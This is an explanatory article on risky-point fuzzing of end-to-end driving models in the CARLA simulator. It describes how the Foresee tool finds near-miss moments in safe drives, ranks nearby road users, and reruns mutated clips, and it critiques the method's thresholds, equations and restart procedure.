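# Risky-point fuzzing of end-to-end driving models: testing the moments of a simulated drive most likely to end in a collision

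## Simulated drives, end-to-end models and fuzz testing

Risky-point fuzzing tests self-driving software in a simulator. The tester takes a simulated drive that ended safely, finds the moments when the car came closest to a collision, and reruns a few seconds around each one with small changes to the nearby traffic. A collision in a rerun exposes a failure that the original drive did not. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) developed the fullest version of the method so far, a tool called Foresee, in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. They tested it mainly on InterFuser and TransFuser, two neural networks that drive a car in the CARLA simulator.

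Developers do most of this kind of testing in simulators because trials on real roads are slow, expensive and legally restricted, and rarely produce dangerous situations. But a single simulated drive can take several minutes of computing, and most drives end without incident, so a tester looking for collisions also spends computing time on uneventful drives. Risky-point fuzzing is meant to get more out of drives the tester has already run.

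### A drive in CARLA

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of city driving that comes with street layouts, buildings and vehicles. Researchers and companies still use it widely, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a standard platform for developing and comparing driving algorithms. *CARJAN* (2025) describes the simulator's two parts: a server that computes the physics and draws the images, and a Python client program that places the road users, sets the weather and controls the run.

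The software under test drives one car, the ego vehicle. At each step, CARLA generates simulated data for the car's sensors, including camera images, GPS readings and distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR). The software returns steering, throttle and brake commands. CARLA applies them, advances the scene by one frame and generates the next set of sensor data. This is a closed loop, since each command changes what the software receives next. A test on recorded video is open-loop because the software's commands have no effect on the footage. The closed loop can also run on simulated time, so that a slow computer makes the test take longer but doesn't reduce the time the car has to react.

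All other road users are called NPCs (non-playable characters), a term from video games. The simulator moves these vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians according to scripts. A scenario is a type of traffic situation, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. Many of CARLA's scenarios are based on the "pre-crash" situations that the US road-safety agency NHTSA compiles from police reports. A route is one concrete test drive within a scenario. It consists of a starting state, which sets the position and speed of everything in the scene, and a path that the ego vehicle must follow. CARLA's standard test protocol gives the path as a sparse list of GPS points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, and the software must navigate between them.

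Naziri and colleagues used 120 routes in their main experiments, all on one CARLA map, Town10, in sunny weather. The routes belong to five scenarios, numbered as in CARLA.

| Scenario | What the ego vehicle has to handle | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Other road users cross in front of it | 16 |
| 4 | An obstacle appears after a turn | 46 |
| 7 | Other vehicles run a red light | 19 |
| 8 | An unprotected left turn, yielding to traffic | 19 |
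| 9 | A right turn, yielding to crossing traffic | 20 |

A collision sensor on the ego vehicle logs contact with any object, whether a car, a pedestrian or a lamp post. The sensor is dependable: in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) drove another vehicle into the back of the ego vehicle in 100 different scenarios, and their detector registered all 100 crashes. The sensor does not identify who was at fault, so it logged these collisions even though the other vehicle caused each one.

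### End-to-end models and modular systems

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. The alternative is a chain of separately built modules, each with its own task.

TransFuser is a fairly simple example of an end-to-end model. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that receives images from three cameras, joined into one wide picture, and a LiDAR scan, converted to an overhead grid that reaches 32 metres ahead. The network combines the two with attention, a mechanism that lets it relate distant parts of its input, such as a traffic light across the junction and a car coming from the left. It outputs four waypoints, which are points on the ground that the car should pass through next. Two PID controllers, standard feedback formulas that correct steering and speed according to the error,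 turn the waypoints into commands. The network learned by imitating a rule-based "expert" that drove through CARLA's towns with access to the simulator's internal data. Training on 228,000 recorded frames brought the network's waypoints closer to the expert's.

TransFuser imitates its expert imperfectly. On long routes in dense traffic, Chitta and colleagues counted 2.45 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre for TransFuser and 0.28 for the expert. The model uses sensor readings from a single time step and keeps no record of earlier ones, although Naziri and colleagues describe it as combining "spatial and temporal features". Whether a model uses earlier readings matters for any test that starts in the middle of a drive.

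*Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces InterFuser, a similar model with an added layer of protection. The inputs are again three cameras and a LiDAR, plus an enlarged crop from the centre of the front image for distant traffic lights. The network outputs ten waypoints and a map of the car's surroundings divided into one-metre squares. For each square, the map gives the probability that an object is there and the object's position, size, heading and speed. The network also outputs the state of the traffic light, whether there is a stop sign, and whether the car is at an intersection.

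A hand-written safety controller then takes these outputs and picks out the likely objects from the map. It tracks how each has moved, projects that movement forward, and computes how far the ego vehicle can safely travel. It sets the speed from this distance, and brakes to a halt if the light is not green or a stop sign is ahead. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so a model that finishes its route but hits one car scores 60. When Shao and colleagues removed the controller, the model's score on a benchmark of long routes fell from 51.6 to 43.9. Collisions with vehicles rose from 0.09 to 0.13 per kilometre, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. In June 2022 InterFuser led CARLA's public leaderboard with a driving score of 76.18, against 61.18 for TransFuser.

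Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, has a modular design. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists its modules. Perception detects lanes, signs and other road users; localization works out where the car is; prediction estimates where the others will go. Routing chooses the roads, planning computes a collision-free trajectory, and control converts it into commands. Engineers can inspect the data passed between modules, which helps them trace faults. Kim and colleagues, for instance, traced a collision in Autoware, another modular system, to two modules. Perception and planning both treated the car as a point without width, so the edge of the bumper hit an obstacle during a turn.

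Whether InterFuser and TransFuser count as "end-to-end" is disputed, and Foresee's developers have classified them both ways. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2024), in a draft also titled *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, reserved the term for single networks such as NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which predicts steering, braking and acceleration directly. They classified InterFuser and TransFuser as "multi-module" systems and left end-to-end systems for future work. The 2026 paper calls the same two models end-to-end and contrasts them with Apollo. Both usages are defensible, because a single network, trained as a whole, converts sensor data into waypoints, but hand-written controllers do the rest, with InterFuser's safety controller playing a substantial role. The broader 2026 usage matches how Chitta and colleagues and Shao and colleagues describe their own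 models.

The choice of name does not affect how Foresee works, because the tool uses logged positions, speeds and headings and needs no access to the inside of the driving software. It does affect how one interprets a failure. When InterFuser hits a car, the network may have missed the car, or the safety controller may have misjudged the car's future path, and a count of collisions does not distinguish these causes.

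### Fuzzing whole drives

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds another program large numbers of altered inputs and checks whether it crashes. In driving tests, the input is a traffic scene. The fuzzer starts from a seed, a valid scene, and mutates it by moving a pedestrian or changing a car's speed. It runs the resulting drive in the simulator and scores what happened. It then mutates the most promising variants and repeats the process until the time budget runs out.

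The fuzzer uses a score because collisions are rare. If it learned only "crash" or "no crash", nearly all runs would have the same result and give the search no direction, so designers use a graded measure such as the smallest distance to another road user. Even a graded measure can mislead the search. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) describes a case in which the ego vehicle follows another car into a right turn while a pedestrian crosses. When the leading car travels at 3 metres per second, the ego vehicle detects the hidden pedestrian too late and hits them. At 4 metres per second, the pedestrian comes into view earlier and the ego vehicle stops in time. At 2 metres per second, the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop. A search that moved steadily towards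 slower or faster traffic could miss the collision, because it happens at a speed between two safe ones.

Two older tools show how testers searched before Foresee, and both rerun the whole drive for every variant. AV-Fuzzer, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, tests Apollo with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. Each member of the population is a complete drive, written as a list of maneuvers for every NPC: change speed, follow the lane, change lane. The algorithm swaps NPCs between drives and replaces single maneuvers at random. Its score is the safety potential

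δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to come to a comfortable stop. The lowest δ during the drive counts, and drives with low values are more likely to survive into the next generation. When one drive comes out especially low, the main search pauses and a "local fuzzer" tries close variants of it at twice the usual mutation rate. If the scores stop improving, the search restarts from drives as different as possible from all earlier ones.

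DriveFuzz, the 2022 tool of Kim and colleagues, runs in CARLA and varies more of the scene: vehicles, pedestrians, weather, and invisible slippery patches on the road. In each cycle it adds one road user or one slippery patch, produces a batch of variants, and runs them all. Any collision, traffic violation or long standstill goes into a bug report. If a whole batch passes without one, DriveFuzz computes for each drive

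score = −(#ha + #hb + #ht + #os + #us + c/md).

The first five terms count hard accelerations, hard brakings, hard turns, oversteers and understeers. The last term grows as md, the minimum distance to any other road user, shrinks, and c is an adjustable weight. The variant with the lowest score becomes the starting point of the next cycle, so the scene gradually fills up. In six hours on Autoware, starting from the same seed, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviors with the score and 10 without it.

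Naziri and colleagues use both tools to show how slow whole-drive fuzzing is. They cite 19 violations in 360 minutes for DriveFuzz, or about 19 minutes each, and 50 failures in 1,000 simulations for AV-Fuzzer, or 20 simulations each. However, the DriveFuzz number comes from one seed, which had already exposed a bug, and the 19 misbehaviors trace back to only three defects in Autoware. The AV-Fuzzer number comes from Zhong and colleagues, who reran the tool in CARLA and counted only violations that differed sufficiently from one another. Still, Li and colleagues' own results on Apollo are of the same order. They found 13 violations in 20 hours at 3.6 minutes per simulation, or roughly 21 simulations per violation in city traffic and 33 on a freeway. The driving itself takes up nearly all of this time. Kim and colleagues put the average run at 150 seconds and attribute 94 percent of it to the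 simulator, so a better mutation step saves almost no time unless it leads to fewer or shorter drives.

### Near misses in drives that end safely

Most of that simulated driving ends safely, and whole-drive fuzzers then discard most of it. DriveFuzz keeps one variant from each batch and carries forward only the arrangement of the scene at the start. Suppose a van passes within a metre of the ego vehicle forty seconds into the drive. The close pass lowers the score, but the next variant has to drive those forty seconds again, and the van and the ego vehicle may not meet in the same way.

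Naziri and colleagues build Foresee on near misses, which they define as moments in a collision-free drive when a small change would have caused a collision. Some earlier test generators already took near misses into account. AV-Fuzzer's local fuzzer is designed to search around them, and Kim and colleagues justify the distance term in their score with the example of a car passing one foot from a pedestrian. Naziri and colleagues therefore go too far in calling earlier generators "oblivious" to near misses, but neither tool restarts the simulation at the near miss, as Foresee does. Foresee has many collision-free drives to work with, since 103 of the 120 routes produced no infraction with InterFuser and 111 produced none with TransFuser.

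In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out that most test methods assume a property they call determinacy, meaning that if the software completes a maneuver from some starting state, it would also complete it from every state along the way. They tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most lacked either this property or a related kind of consistency. A safe drive may therefore not show that the software is safe from the states along the way, which is a reason to test from those states too. This also complicates Foresee's method, because software without determinacy may crash after a restart even if the traffic is unchanged, and the tester would learn nothing from such a collision about the effect of changing the traffic.

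The same paper warns against tests that no driver could pass, such as an NPC that cuts in with no room left to brake. Naziri and colleagues agree in principle, since any safe drive will end in a crash if the tester makes the other cars fast enough. They therefore make only small changes and check that the altered scene is still physically possible.

Foresee's published example shows its four steps: forecast, clip, mutate and run. The ego vehicle and an NPC are on crossing paths, but the NPC is slow and they do not collide. After the drive, a component called the forecaster compares the logged movements of the ego vehicle and the nearby NPCs and returns a ranked list of risky points, the timestamps at which a slightly different scene would most likely have produced a collision. The crossing is one of them. Foresee then cuts a clip around it, a new test nominally 6 or 10 seconds long that begins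 shortly before the risky point with the traffic back in place. Next it mutates the scene, in this case by swapping the NPC for a faster model of vehicle. Finally, it runs the clip with the driving software in control again. Foresee runs four of these child tests for each risky point, each with its own set of mutations. In the published one, the faster NPC reaches the crossing at the same time as the ego vehicle, and they collide.

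## How a risky point is defined and found

A risky point is one frame of a finished drive: the frame at which a particular NPC came closest to the ego vehicle. If e(t) is the ego vehicle's position at time t and p_i(t) is the position of NPC number i, the risky point for that NPC is

t_i = the value of t for which |e(t) − p_i(t)| is smallest.

The forecaster finds this time for every NPC that came near enough and returns the times in order of how dangerous the encounters look. Foresee then tests at most one, two or four of these times, depending on the setting.

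Each NPC gives at most one risky point per drive. If the ego vehicle nearly hits a cyclist twice, the list includes only the closer encounter. Two pedestrians crossing side by side give two points a few frames apart, and the clips around those points will be almost identical.

The forecaster sorts the list by a score, using a few geometric tests to put each NPC into one of six risk levels. Most of these tests can use the paths that the road users actually took, because the drive is already over. Naziri and colleagues write that the score is "based on the probability" that the ego vehicle will intersect an NPC's future path, but the procedure they describe doesn't compute a probability.

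### The distance filter and the crossing test

The forecaster first discards every NPC that never came close enough to the ego vehicle, which means within 10 metres for a vehicle and 50 metres for a pedestrian. For each remaining NPC, it stores the NPC's identity and the frame of the closest encounter. Cyclists probably count as vehicles here, since the ranking in the 2024 draft separates only pedestrians from everything else. Naziri and colleagues chose the thresholds in unpublished pilot experiments and do not explain why the range for pedestrians is so much wider.

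A fixed distance threshold excludes fast traffic more readily than slow traffic. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, both at 10 metres per second, and pass the same spot one second apart. Their closest distance is 10/√2, or about 7.1 metres, so the NPC stays on the list. At 15 metres per second, the same one-second gap gives a closest distance of about 10.6 metres, so the forecaster drops the NPC, even though the cars have no more time and a crash would be worse.

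The next test is whether the NPC's path crosses the ego vehicle's path. An NPC counts as crossing if it intersects the ego vehicle's path in any frame of the drive, even if the two reach the crossing at very different times. For example, a car counts if it waits in a side street while the ego vehicle drives past 6 metres in front of it, then pulls out twenty seconds later and drives across the same stretch of road. Ignoring the timing makes some sense, because the two might have collided if the car had pulled out earlier. But the test does not distinguish that car from one that shot through the junction just ahead of the ego vehicle.

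To separate such cases, the forecaster marks a crossing NPC as "critical" if it crossed within a certain distance of the ego vehicle. The 2026 paper does not give this distance, but it must be smaller than the first filter's range to have any effect, because that filter has already removed the NPCs beyond its range.

### The perturbation test for paths that do not cross

An NPC whose path never crosses the ego vehicle's can still be dangerous. A car in the next lane can cause a collision with a small swerve, and the driving software may drive a little differently from one run to the next. For these NPCs, the forecaster generates N slightly altered copies of the ego vehicle's path and checks whether any copy comes within 2 metres of the NPC. Motion planners for cars use a similar technique, called trajectory rollout, to try out many possible paths before choosing one.

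Naziri and colleagues printed the pseudocode in their 2024 draft. The algorithm takes the stretch of the ego vehicle's path from T seconds before the closest encounter to T seconds after it. At each frame k of that stretch it works out the ego vehicle's speed v_k and its yaw rate ω_k, which is how fast the car's heading turns. A copy begins at the start of the stretch and moves forward frame by frame:

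ψ_k = ψ_(k−1) + ω_k·Δt + ε_ψ

x_k = x_(k−1) + (v_k + ε_v)·Δt·cos ψ_k

y_k = y_(k−1) + (v_k + ε_v)·Δt·sin ψ_k

Here ψ is the heading, x and y are the position, and Δt is the time between frames. The errors ε_ψ and ε_v are small random numbers drawn separately for each frame from a range around zero. Without them, the copy would retrace the original path.

These equations correct a typo in the draft, where the two position lines are missing the closing bracket after the speed error. As printed, the time step would multiply only the error, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second would move 10 metres in every frame. It is less clear whether ε_ψ is an error in the yaw rate or in the heading. The text of both versions describes a yaw rate error, which the algorithm would have to multiply by Δt, but the pseudocode adds ε_ψ directly to the heading.

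Naziri and colleagues (2026) keep the copies within "acceptable localization error bounds", citing *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019). Reid and colleagues calculated how accurately a self-driving car must know its own position to be sure that it is in its lane. For local streets, the maximum errors were 0.29 metres in position and 0.50 degrees in orientation. These limits apply to the car's *estimate* of where it is, so they indicate little about how far its actual path may vary between runs. They also do not include a limit for speed or yaw rate. Using them to set ε_ψ and ε_v requires further assumptions, and the 2026 paper does not give the values of ε_ψ, ε_v, N or T.

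### A worked example: a car three metres to the side

The missing values matter. Suppose the ego vehicle drives straight at 10 metres per second and an NPC passes on a parallel path 3 metres to the side, measured between the centres of the two cars. This is ordinary traffic in neighbouring lanes, since Reid and colleagues list lane widths of 2.7 to 3.6 metres for local streets. Two mid-size cars, each 1.85 metres wide, would have 1.15 metres of free space between them. At the 2-metre threshold they would have 15 centimetres, so the test in effect checks whether the cars could almost touch.

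The forecaster flags this NPC only if at least one copy drifts 1 metre sideways. The table shows how far a copy drifts under four readings of "a small heading error". It uses the 0.5-degree limit from Reid and colleagues and assumes 20 frames per second. The errors in the last two rows are random, so those rows give the typical drift (one standard deviation).

| Heading error | Drift after 3 s | Drift after 5 s |
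|---|---|---|
| One fixed error of 0.5° | 0.26 m | 0.44 m |
| A steady extra turn of 0.5° per second | 0.39 m | 1.09 m |
| A new random error of up to ±0.5° in every frame, added to the heading as in the pseudocode | 0.68 m | 1.47 m |
| A new random yaw-rate error of up to ±0.5° per second in every frame, multiplied by Δt | 0.03 m | 0.07 m |

With a fixed error, the copy moves off at a constant small angle and the drift grows in proportion to time. In the pseudocode's version the errors accumulate. Each one changes the heading for the rest of the path, so an error in the first frame pushes the copy sideways in every later frame as well. If σ is the standard deviation of a single error, the typical drift after n frames is

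v·Δt·σ·√(n(n+1)(2n+1)/6),

which grows roughly as time to the power 1.5. Speed errors do not build up in this way. An error of up to ±0.5 metres per second, drawn anew in every frame, typically displaces the copy by only 14 centimetres along the road after five seconds.

In the pseudocode's version, about 7 percent of the copies have drifted at least a metre towards the NPC after three seconds. One such copy is enough to flag the NPC, so the algorithm would flag it about half the time with 10 copies and about 98 percent of the time with 50. If the algorithm instead multiplies the error by Δt, as the text implies, it would almost never flag the NPC.

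The copies also lack a real car's feedback. When InterFuser or TransFuser drifts off its planned path, a controller steers it back, but a copy keeps any heading error it picks up. The test therefore probably overstates how far ordinary variation would carry the car. It also cannot represent a mistake by the network, such as a sudden swerve, which could be much larger than any of these errors.

This test has little effect, because an NPC that fails it stays on the list and only drops from the fifth risk level to the sixth.

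### The ranking

The forecaster now assigns each remaining NPC to one of six levels.

| Level | Type of NPC | How it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-risk crossing pedestrian | Crosses the ego vehicle's path within the limited distance |
| 2 | High-risk crossing vehicle | The same, for a vehicle |
| 3 | Medium-risk crossing pedestrian | Crosses the path, but farther away |
| 4 | Medium-risk crossing vehicle | The same, for a vehicle |
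| 5 | Medium-risk non-crossing vehicle | At least one altered copy of the ego vehicle's path comes within 2 metres |
| 6 | Low-risk non-crossing vehicle | No copy comes within 2 metres |

Within a level, the NPC that came closer ranks higher. Naziri and colleagues describe this tie-break as closeness to the ego vehicle's *trajectory*. Taken literally, that would not separate any of the NPCs in the first four levels, since they all cross the trajectory and so are at distance zero from it. The tie-break works there only if it uses the distance between the NPC and the ego vehicle at the same moment, which the forecaster has already computed.

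The table has no level for a pedestrian who does not cross. According to the 2024 draft, levels 5 and 6 include every NPC that fails the crossing test, whatever its type, so these pedestrians presumably fall there under the label "vehicle". A pedestrian standing at the kerb a metre from the passing car would then rank no higher than level 5, even though one step forward could put them in front of it.

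The forecaster discards nothing after the distance filter, so the list also includes encounters that it rates as low-risk. The ranking therefore matters most when Foresee tests only one point per drive. With a maximum of four, Foresee often tests the whole list, because the 103 InterFuser routes gave about 275 points at that setting, fewer than three per route.

### Time-to-collision and closest encounters

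Traffic researchers were measuring how close road users come to colliding long before self-driving cars existed. Their most widely used measure is time-to-collision (TTC), which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to a 1972 paper by Hayward. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define it for two road users A₁ and A₂ at time t as

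TTC(A₁, A₂, t) = min({s ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t+s), p₂(t+s)) = 0} ∪ {∞}),

where p₁ and p₂ are predicted positions and d is the distance between them. In words, it is the time until the two collide if both carry on as predicted, and it is infinite if the prediction contains no collision. The simplest prediction is that each keeps its present speed and direction. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one travelling at 10, has a TTC of four seconds.

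TTC works well when one car follows another but much less well at junctions. If two mid-size cars on crossing roads, each travelling at a steady 10 metres per second, reach the crossing point 0.8 seconds apart, they miss each other by about 0.9 metres. The TTC is infinite throughout, because the cars' predicted positions never overlap at the same moment. Westhofen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness and advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections. Most of Foresee's scenarios involve turns or crossing traffic, so a forecaster that relied only on low TTC values would miss many close calls. The crossing test detects the near miss in this example because it checks only whether the paths meet.

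Post-encroachment time would describe the same encounter better. It is the time between the first car leaving the shared patch of road and the second car entering it, which here is a fraction of a second. For the car that waits in the side street and pulls out twenty seconds later, it would be close to twenty seconds, which would distinguish the two encounters. Foresee does not compute post-encroachment time and can distinguish them only by distance.

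The standard measure most similar to a risky point is what Westhofen and colleagues call the time to closest encounter, the time from now until two road users will be nearest to each other. The distance of closest encounter is how far apart they will be at that moment. Both are normally computed from predicted paths. Computing them from the start of a drive, using the recorded paths instead, gives exactly the frame and distance that Foresee stores for each NPC. Foresee adds the order in which it tests those frames.

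That order also distinguishes the method from selecting NPCs by distance alone. Distance determines which NPCs are listed, which frame is used for each and how ties are broken, but the type of road user and the crossing test come first in the ranking. Naziri and colleagues also tried a version that keeps only the distance filter and takes NPCs in order of appearance. With InterFuser, it produced far fewer collisions per point.

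Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, raise a broader objection to measures such as TTC. They argue that these measures miss many dangerous stretches in large collections of recorded traffic because they consider two vehicles at a time and apply fixed thresholds. Foresee's forecaster also compares the ego vehicle with each NPC separately, using fixed limits of 10, 50 and 2 metres. If a van hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle's cameras, the forecaster assesses the van and the pedestrian separately. It may rate neither encounter as serious, and it cannot account for the van making the encounter with the pedestrian more dangerous. Some misses of this kind are acceptable in a forecaster, though, because the simulation that follows includes all the road users near the ego vehicle.

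### Risky points without near misses, and near misses without risky points

A risky point is a guess, made from the log with little computation, at when a near miss occurred in the drive. Only a new run can show whether the guess was right, and even if four small changes fail to cause a collision, a fifth might have caused one.

The definition can pick out a harmless moment, such as when the ego vehicle is stopped 3 metres behind another car at a red light. If both cars are just under 5 metres long, their centres are about 8 metres apart, which is within the 10-metre limit. If they are never closer during the drive, the risky point for that NPC falls while both are standing still. Any danger came a few seconds earlier, when the ego vehicle had to notice the stopped car and brake. The clip starts 3 or 5 seconds before the risky point, so it may include the braking, but not if the closest frame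 comes late in a long wait.

The forecaster also misses failures that do not involve another road user. If a driving model is about to drift into a lamp post on an empty street, no NPC is within range, so the list is empty. With six-second clips and one point per route, Foresee had about 91 points to test on InterFuser's 103 routes and 78 on TransFuser's 111. Some of the routes without a point may have had clips that could not run, but on many of them probably no NPC came close enough.

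Foresee finds collisions with objects, provided that an NPC is nearby. In a test on Apollo, 21 of the 30 failures were of this type. Naziri and colleagues explain that when an NPC approached the car's lane, Apollo planned a sharp avoiding maneuver. The car then weaved from side to side, and in some runs it left the lane and hit a wall, pole or bench. The NPC triggered the failure without being part of the collision, so the encounter was still a good moment to test. Foresee would miss a steering fault that appears without such a trigger, unless an NPC happened to pass at the right moment.

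The ranking gives its strangest results with distant pedestrians. A pedestrian may be 45 metres down a side street when the ego vehicle drives by, and walk across its path half a minute later. This pedestrian passes the 50-metre filter and counts as crossing, so the ranking puts them at level 3 or riskier. A car that passes 3 metres to the side on a parallel path is ranked no riskier than level 5. If Foresee tests only one point, it tests the pedestrian rather than the car. Yet at 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian covers only 14 metres in ten seconds, so no small change to their movement could produce a collision in a ten-second clip.

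Putting pedestrians first is easier to defend as a judgement about harm, since a car that hits a pedestrian is more likely to kill someone than a car that scrapes another car. But Naziri and colleagues present the order as a ranking by likelihood of collision, and they offer no evidence that pedestrian encounters are more likely to end in a collision. With InterFuser, ten-second clips and up to four points per route, about 9 of the 94 collisions involved pedestrians. This is consistent with vehicle encounters being more likely to end in a collision, although the number depends on how many pedestrians the routes contain. Neither justification holds for a 45-metre encounter. A narrower range for pedestrians, or a limit on the time between the two crossings, would fix this.

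### Can simple measures predict the failures?

Naziri and colleagues tested whether a near miss is just an encounter with a very low TTC or a very short distance, in which case a tester would not need a forecaster with several steps. They used logs from their exhaustive search, a reference run on InterFuser that treats every second of each drive as a risky point. From these logs they took the most critical encounters between the ego vehicle and an NPC, recorded the minimum TTC, relative distance and relative speed of each, and labelled each by whether fuzzing had led to a failure. For each of the five scenarios, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the label from the three numbers.

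The classifiers caught many of the failures, but most of the encounters they flagged did not lead to one. Precision, the share of flagged encounters that led to a failure, was between 0.12 and 0.41. Recall, the share of failures that the classifier flagged, was between 0.64 and 0.86 in four scenarios and 0.31 in Scenario 9. The Scenario 9 figure is based on very little data, because the exhaustive search found only about seven collisions per clip length there. Naziri and colleagues do not report what share of all encounters led to failures, so it is unclear how much better the classifiers were than guessing. A precision of 0.12 would be six times that of guessing if 2 percent of encounters led to failures, but only 1.2 times if 10 percent did.

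The classifiers linked some surprising conditions to failure. In Scenario 3, failures occurred with the NPC more than 150 metres away and a minimum TTC above 1,482 seconds, or nearly 25 minutes. Scenario 4 had failures at distances of up to 84 metres, and Scenario 9 had some with a TTC above 30 seconds. Scenario 8 was less surprising, with failures at 3.29 metres or less and low relative speeds.

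Naziri and colleagues conclude that the failures are subtle. They argue that collisions arise from combinations of conditions and rarely from one extreme value, so Foresee must be finding weaknesses that a simple check would miss. They also cite the result as evidence that their test drives were not already so close to a collision that any change would have caused one. TTC's known weakness at junctions gives this reading some support. Whether two paths cross or who has to yield can't be determined from three summary numbers, so a classifier that has only those numbers may do badly even when the failures follow a clear pattern.

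But some of these failures may have little to do with a near miss. An NPC 150 metres away with a TTC of 1,482 seconds is approaching at about a tenth of a metre per second, and would come only 3 metres nearer in half a minute. It is very hard to see how a small change to that encounter could cause a collision. More likely, the ego vehicle hit something else or the restart itself disrupted the driving software, which is a real possibility given Li and colleagues' findings on determinacy. Rerunning the same clips with the traffic unchanged would help to show whether the mutation was responsible, since it cannot have caused a collision that still happens without it.

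Both explanations can be right, for different scenarios. Slow encounters at 3 metres, as in Scenario 8, are plausible near misses that a check for high closing speeds would overlook, while the distant failures in Scenario 3 don't look like near misses. The distant failures are also weak evidence about Foresee's own results, because they come from the exhaustive search, which restarts the drive at every second whether or not an NPC is near. Foresee's distance filter would have discarded an NPC 150 metres away at the outset. To show that the collisions Foresee finds are subtle, Naziri and colleagues would have to train the same classifiers on the points the forecaster selects.

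## Cutting a clip and restarting the drive in the middle

To test a risky point, Foresee has to restart the drive at a moment when the ego vehicle and the traffic around it were already moving. If the restart recreates that moment inaccurately, it can cause a collision by itself, and Foresee would still count that collision.

### From a timestamp to a route file

The clip nominally runs from rp − o_b to rp + o_a, where rp is the time of the risky point and o_b and o_a are the offsets before and after it. Naziri and colleagues always set the two offsets equal, at 3 or 5 seconds. With 5-second offsets, the clip for a risky point 42 seconds into the drive covers seconds 37 to 47.

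For the start of this clip, Foresee uses the location, direction and vehicle model of each NPC at second 37, along with the exact location of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's location becomes the first waypoint of a new route. For the last waypoint, Foresee takes the valid waypoints from the log of the original drive and picks the one nearest to where the ego vehicle was at second 47. Clips that ended exactly where the ego vehicle had been often failed to run, because CARLA accepts only certain waypoints as part of a route. Foresee writes both waypoints into a new route file, which CARLA can run like any other route. In the pseudocode in Naziri and colleagues' 2024 draft, Foresee builds the clip once per risky point and then mutates it separately for each child test, so all four child tests share the same starting time and route.

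The clip therefore ends when the ego vehicle reaches the last waypoint, not after a fixed time. If the vehicle meets a red light after the restart, it has to wait before driving on. Naziri and colleagues report average running times of 15 seconds for six-second clips and 30 seconds for ten-second clips, and attribute the extra time to traffic lights and vehicles that got stuck. They also use these averages to estimate computing time, so part of the extra time may come from a simulator running slower than real time. If most of the extra time is simulated time, the typical ten-second clip differs a lot from the ten seconds of driving it was meant to repeat. A collision in such a clip could happen long after the encounter that the forecaster picked.

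Choosing the nearest valid waypoint can also go wrong when the ego vehicle barely moves. If it stood at a red light from second 37 to second 47, the route starts and ends in almost the same place, and the nearest valid waypoint may lie behind the car. Naziri and colleagues do not mention a check for this, but they found that clips shorter than the ones they used were likely to be invalid, as one would expect if the start and end came too close together. A risky point near the start of a drive, such as at second 2, would need a clip that begins before the drive does, so the exhaustive search skips the first o_b seconds.

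When Foresee saves the NPCs' locations, it raises them by 2 metres, and the vehicles then fall onto the road. It does this because some sensors at the starting point in CARLA's maps are invisible objects, and a vehicle placed directly on the road can collide with one, which would inflate the collision count. The fall takes about 0.64 seconds and ends at 6.3 metres per second, or 23 kilometres per hour. An NPC can't steer, brake or accelerate while its wheels are off the ground, so it loses about a fifth of the three seconds that a six-second clip allows before the risky point. During the fall, the ego vehicle's cameras and LiDAR also register a car in mid-air, which is unlikely to have appeared in the training data of either InterFuser or TransFuser.

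### Speeds, lights, scripts and memory

Neither the 2024 draft nor the 2026 paper lists speed among the saved values. This is odd, because the forecaster already logs the speed of every NPC, and Naziri and colleagues include velocities in the initial state of an ordinary test. The released code may still restore speeds. If it does not, every vehicle begins the clip at rest, which would greatly affect a near miss.

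Suppose the ego vehicle was travelling at 10 metres per second and an NPC on a crossing road at 5, and both restart from rest and accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. A vehicle that has to regain speed v at acceleration a reaches the crossing v/(2a) seconds later than in the original drive. That is 1.67 seconds for the ego vehicle and 0.83 seconds for the NPC, so the timing between them shifts by 0.83 seconds. If the ego vehicle originally cleared the crossing point 0.8 seconds ahead of the NPC, the two now arrive at almost the same time. If it came 0.8 seconds behind, the gap doubles and the near miss disappears. Either way, the restart changes the encounter more than a small mutation would.

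Naziri and colleagues list a direction for each NPC but only a location for the ego vehicle, so its heading is also missing. The lane's direction is a good substitute on a straight road, but in the middle of a turn, a car aligned with the lane could easily point a few degrees away from its original heading.

The saved values do not include the phase of the traffic lights, so the lights may restart in a different phase. In Scenario 7, an NPC runs a red light while the ego vehicle has right of way. If the phase changes, the ego vehicle may face the red light instead, and the clip no longer tests the same situation. Such a change could explain the long waits at traffic lights, but an ego vehicle that starts from rest could also reach a light later than before and miss the green.

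Restarting the drive also requires restoring what each NPC was scripted to do next, because its location and direction do not determine this. A pedestrian halfway across the road might be about to walk on, stop or turn back, and a car at a given spot in a junction could be turning or going straight.

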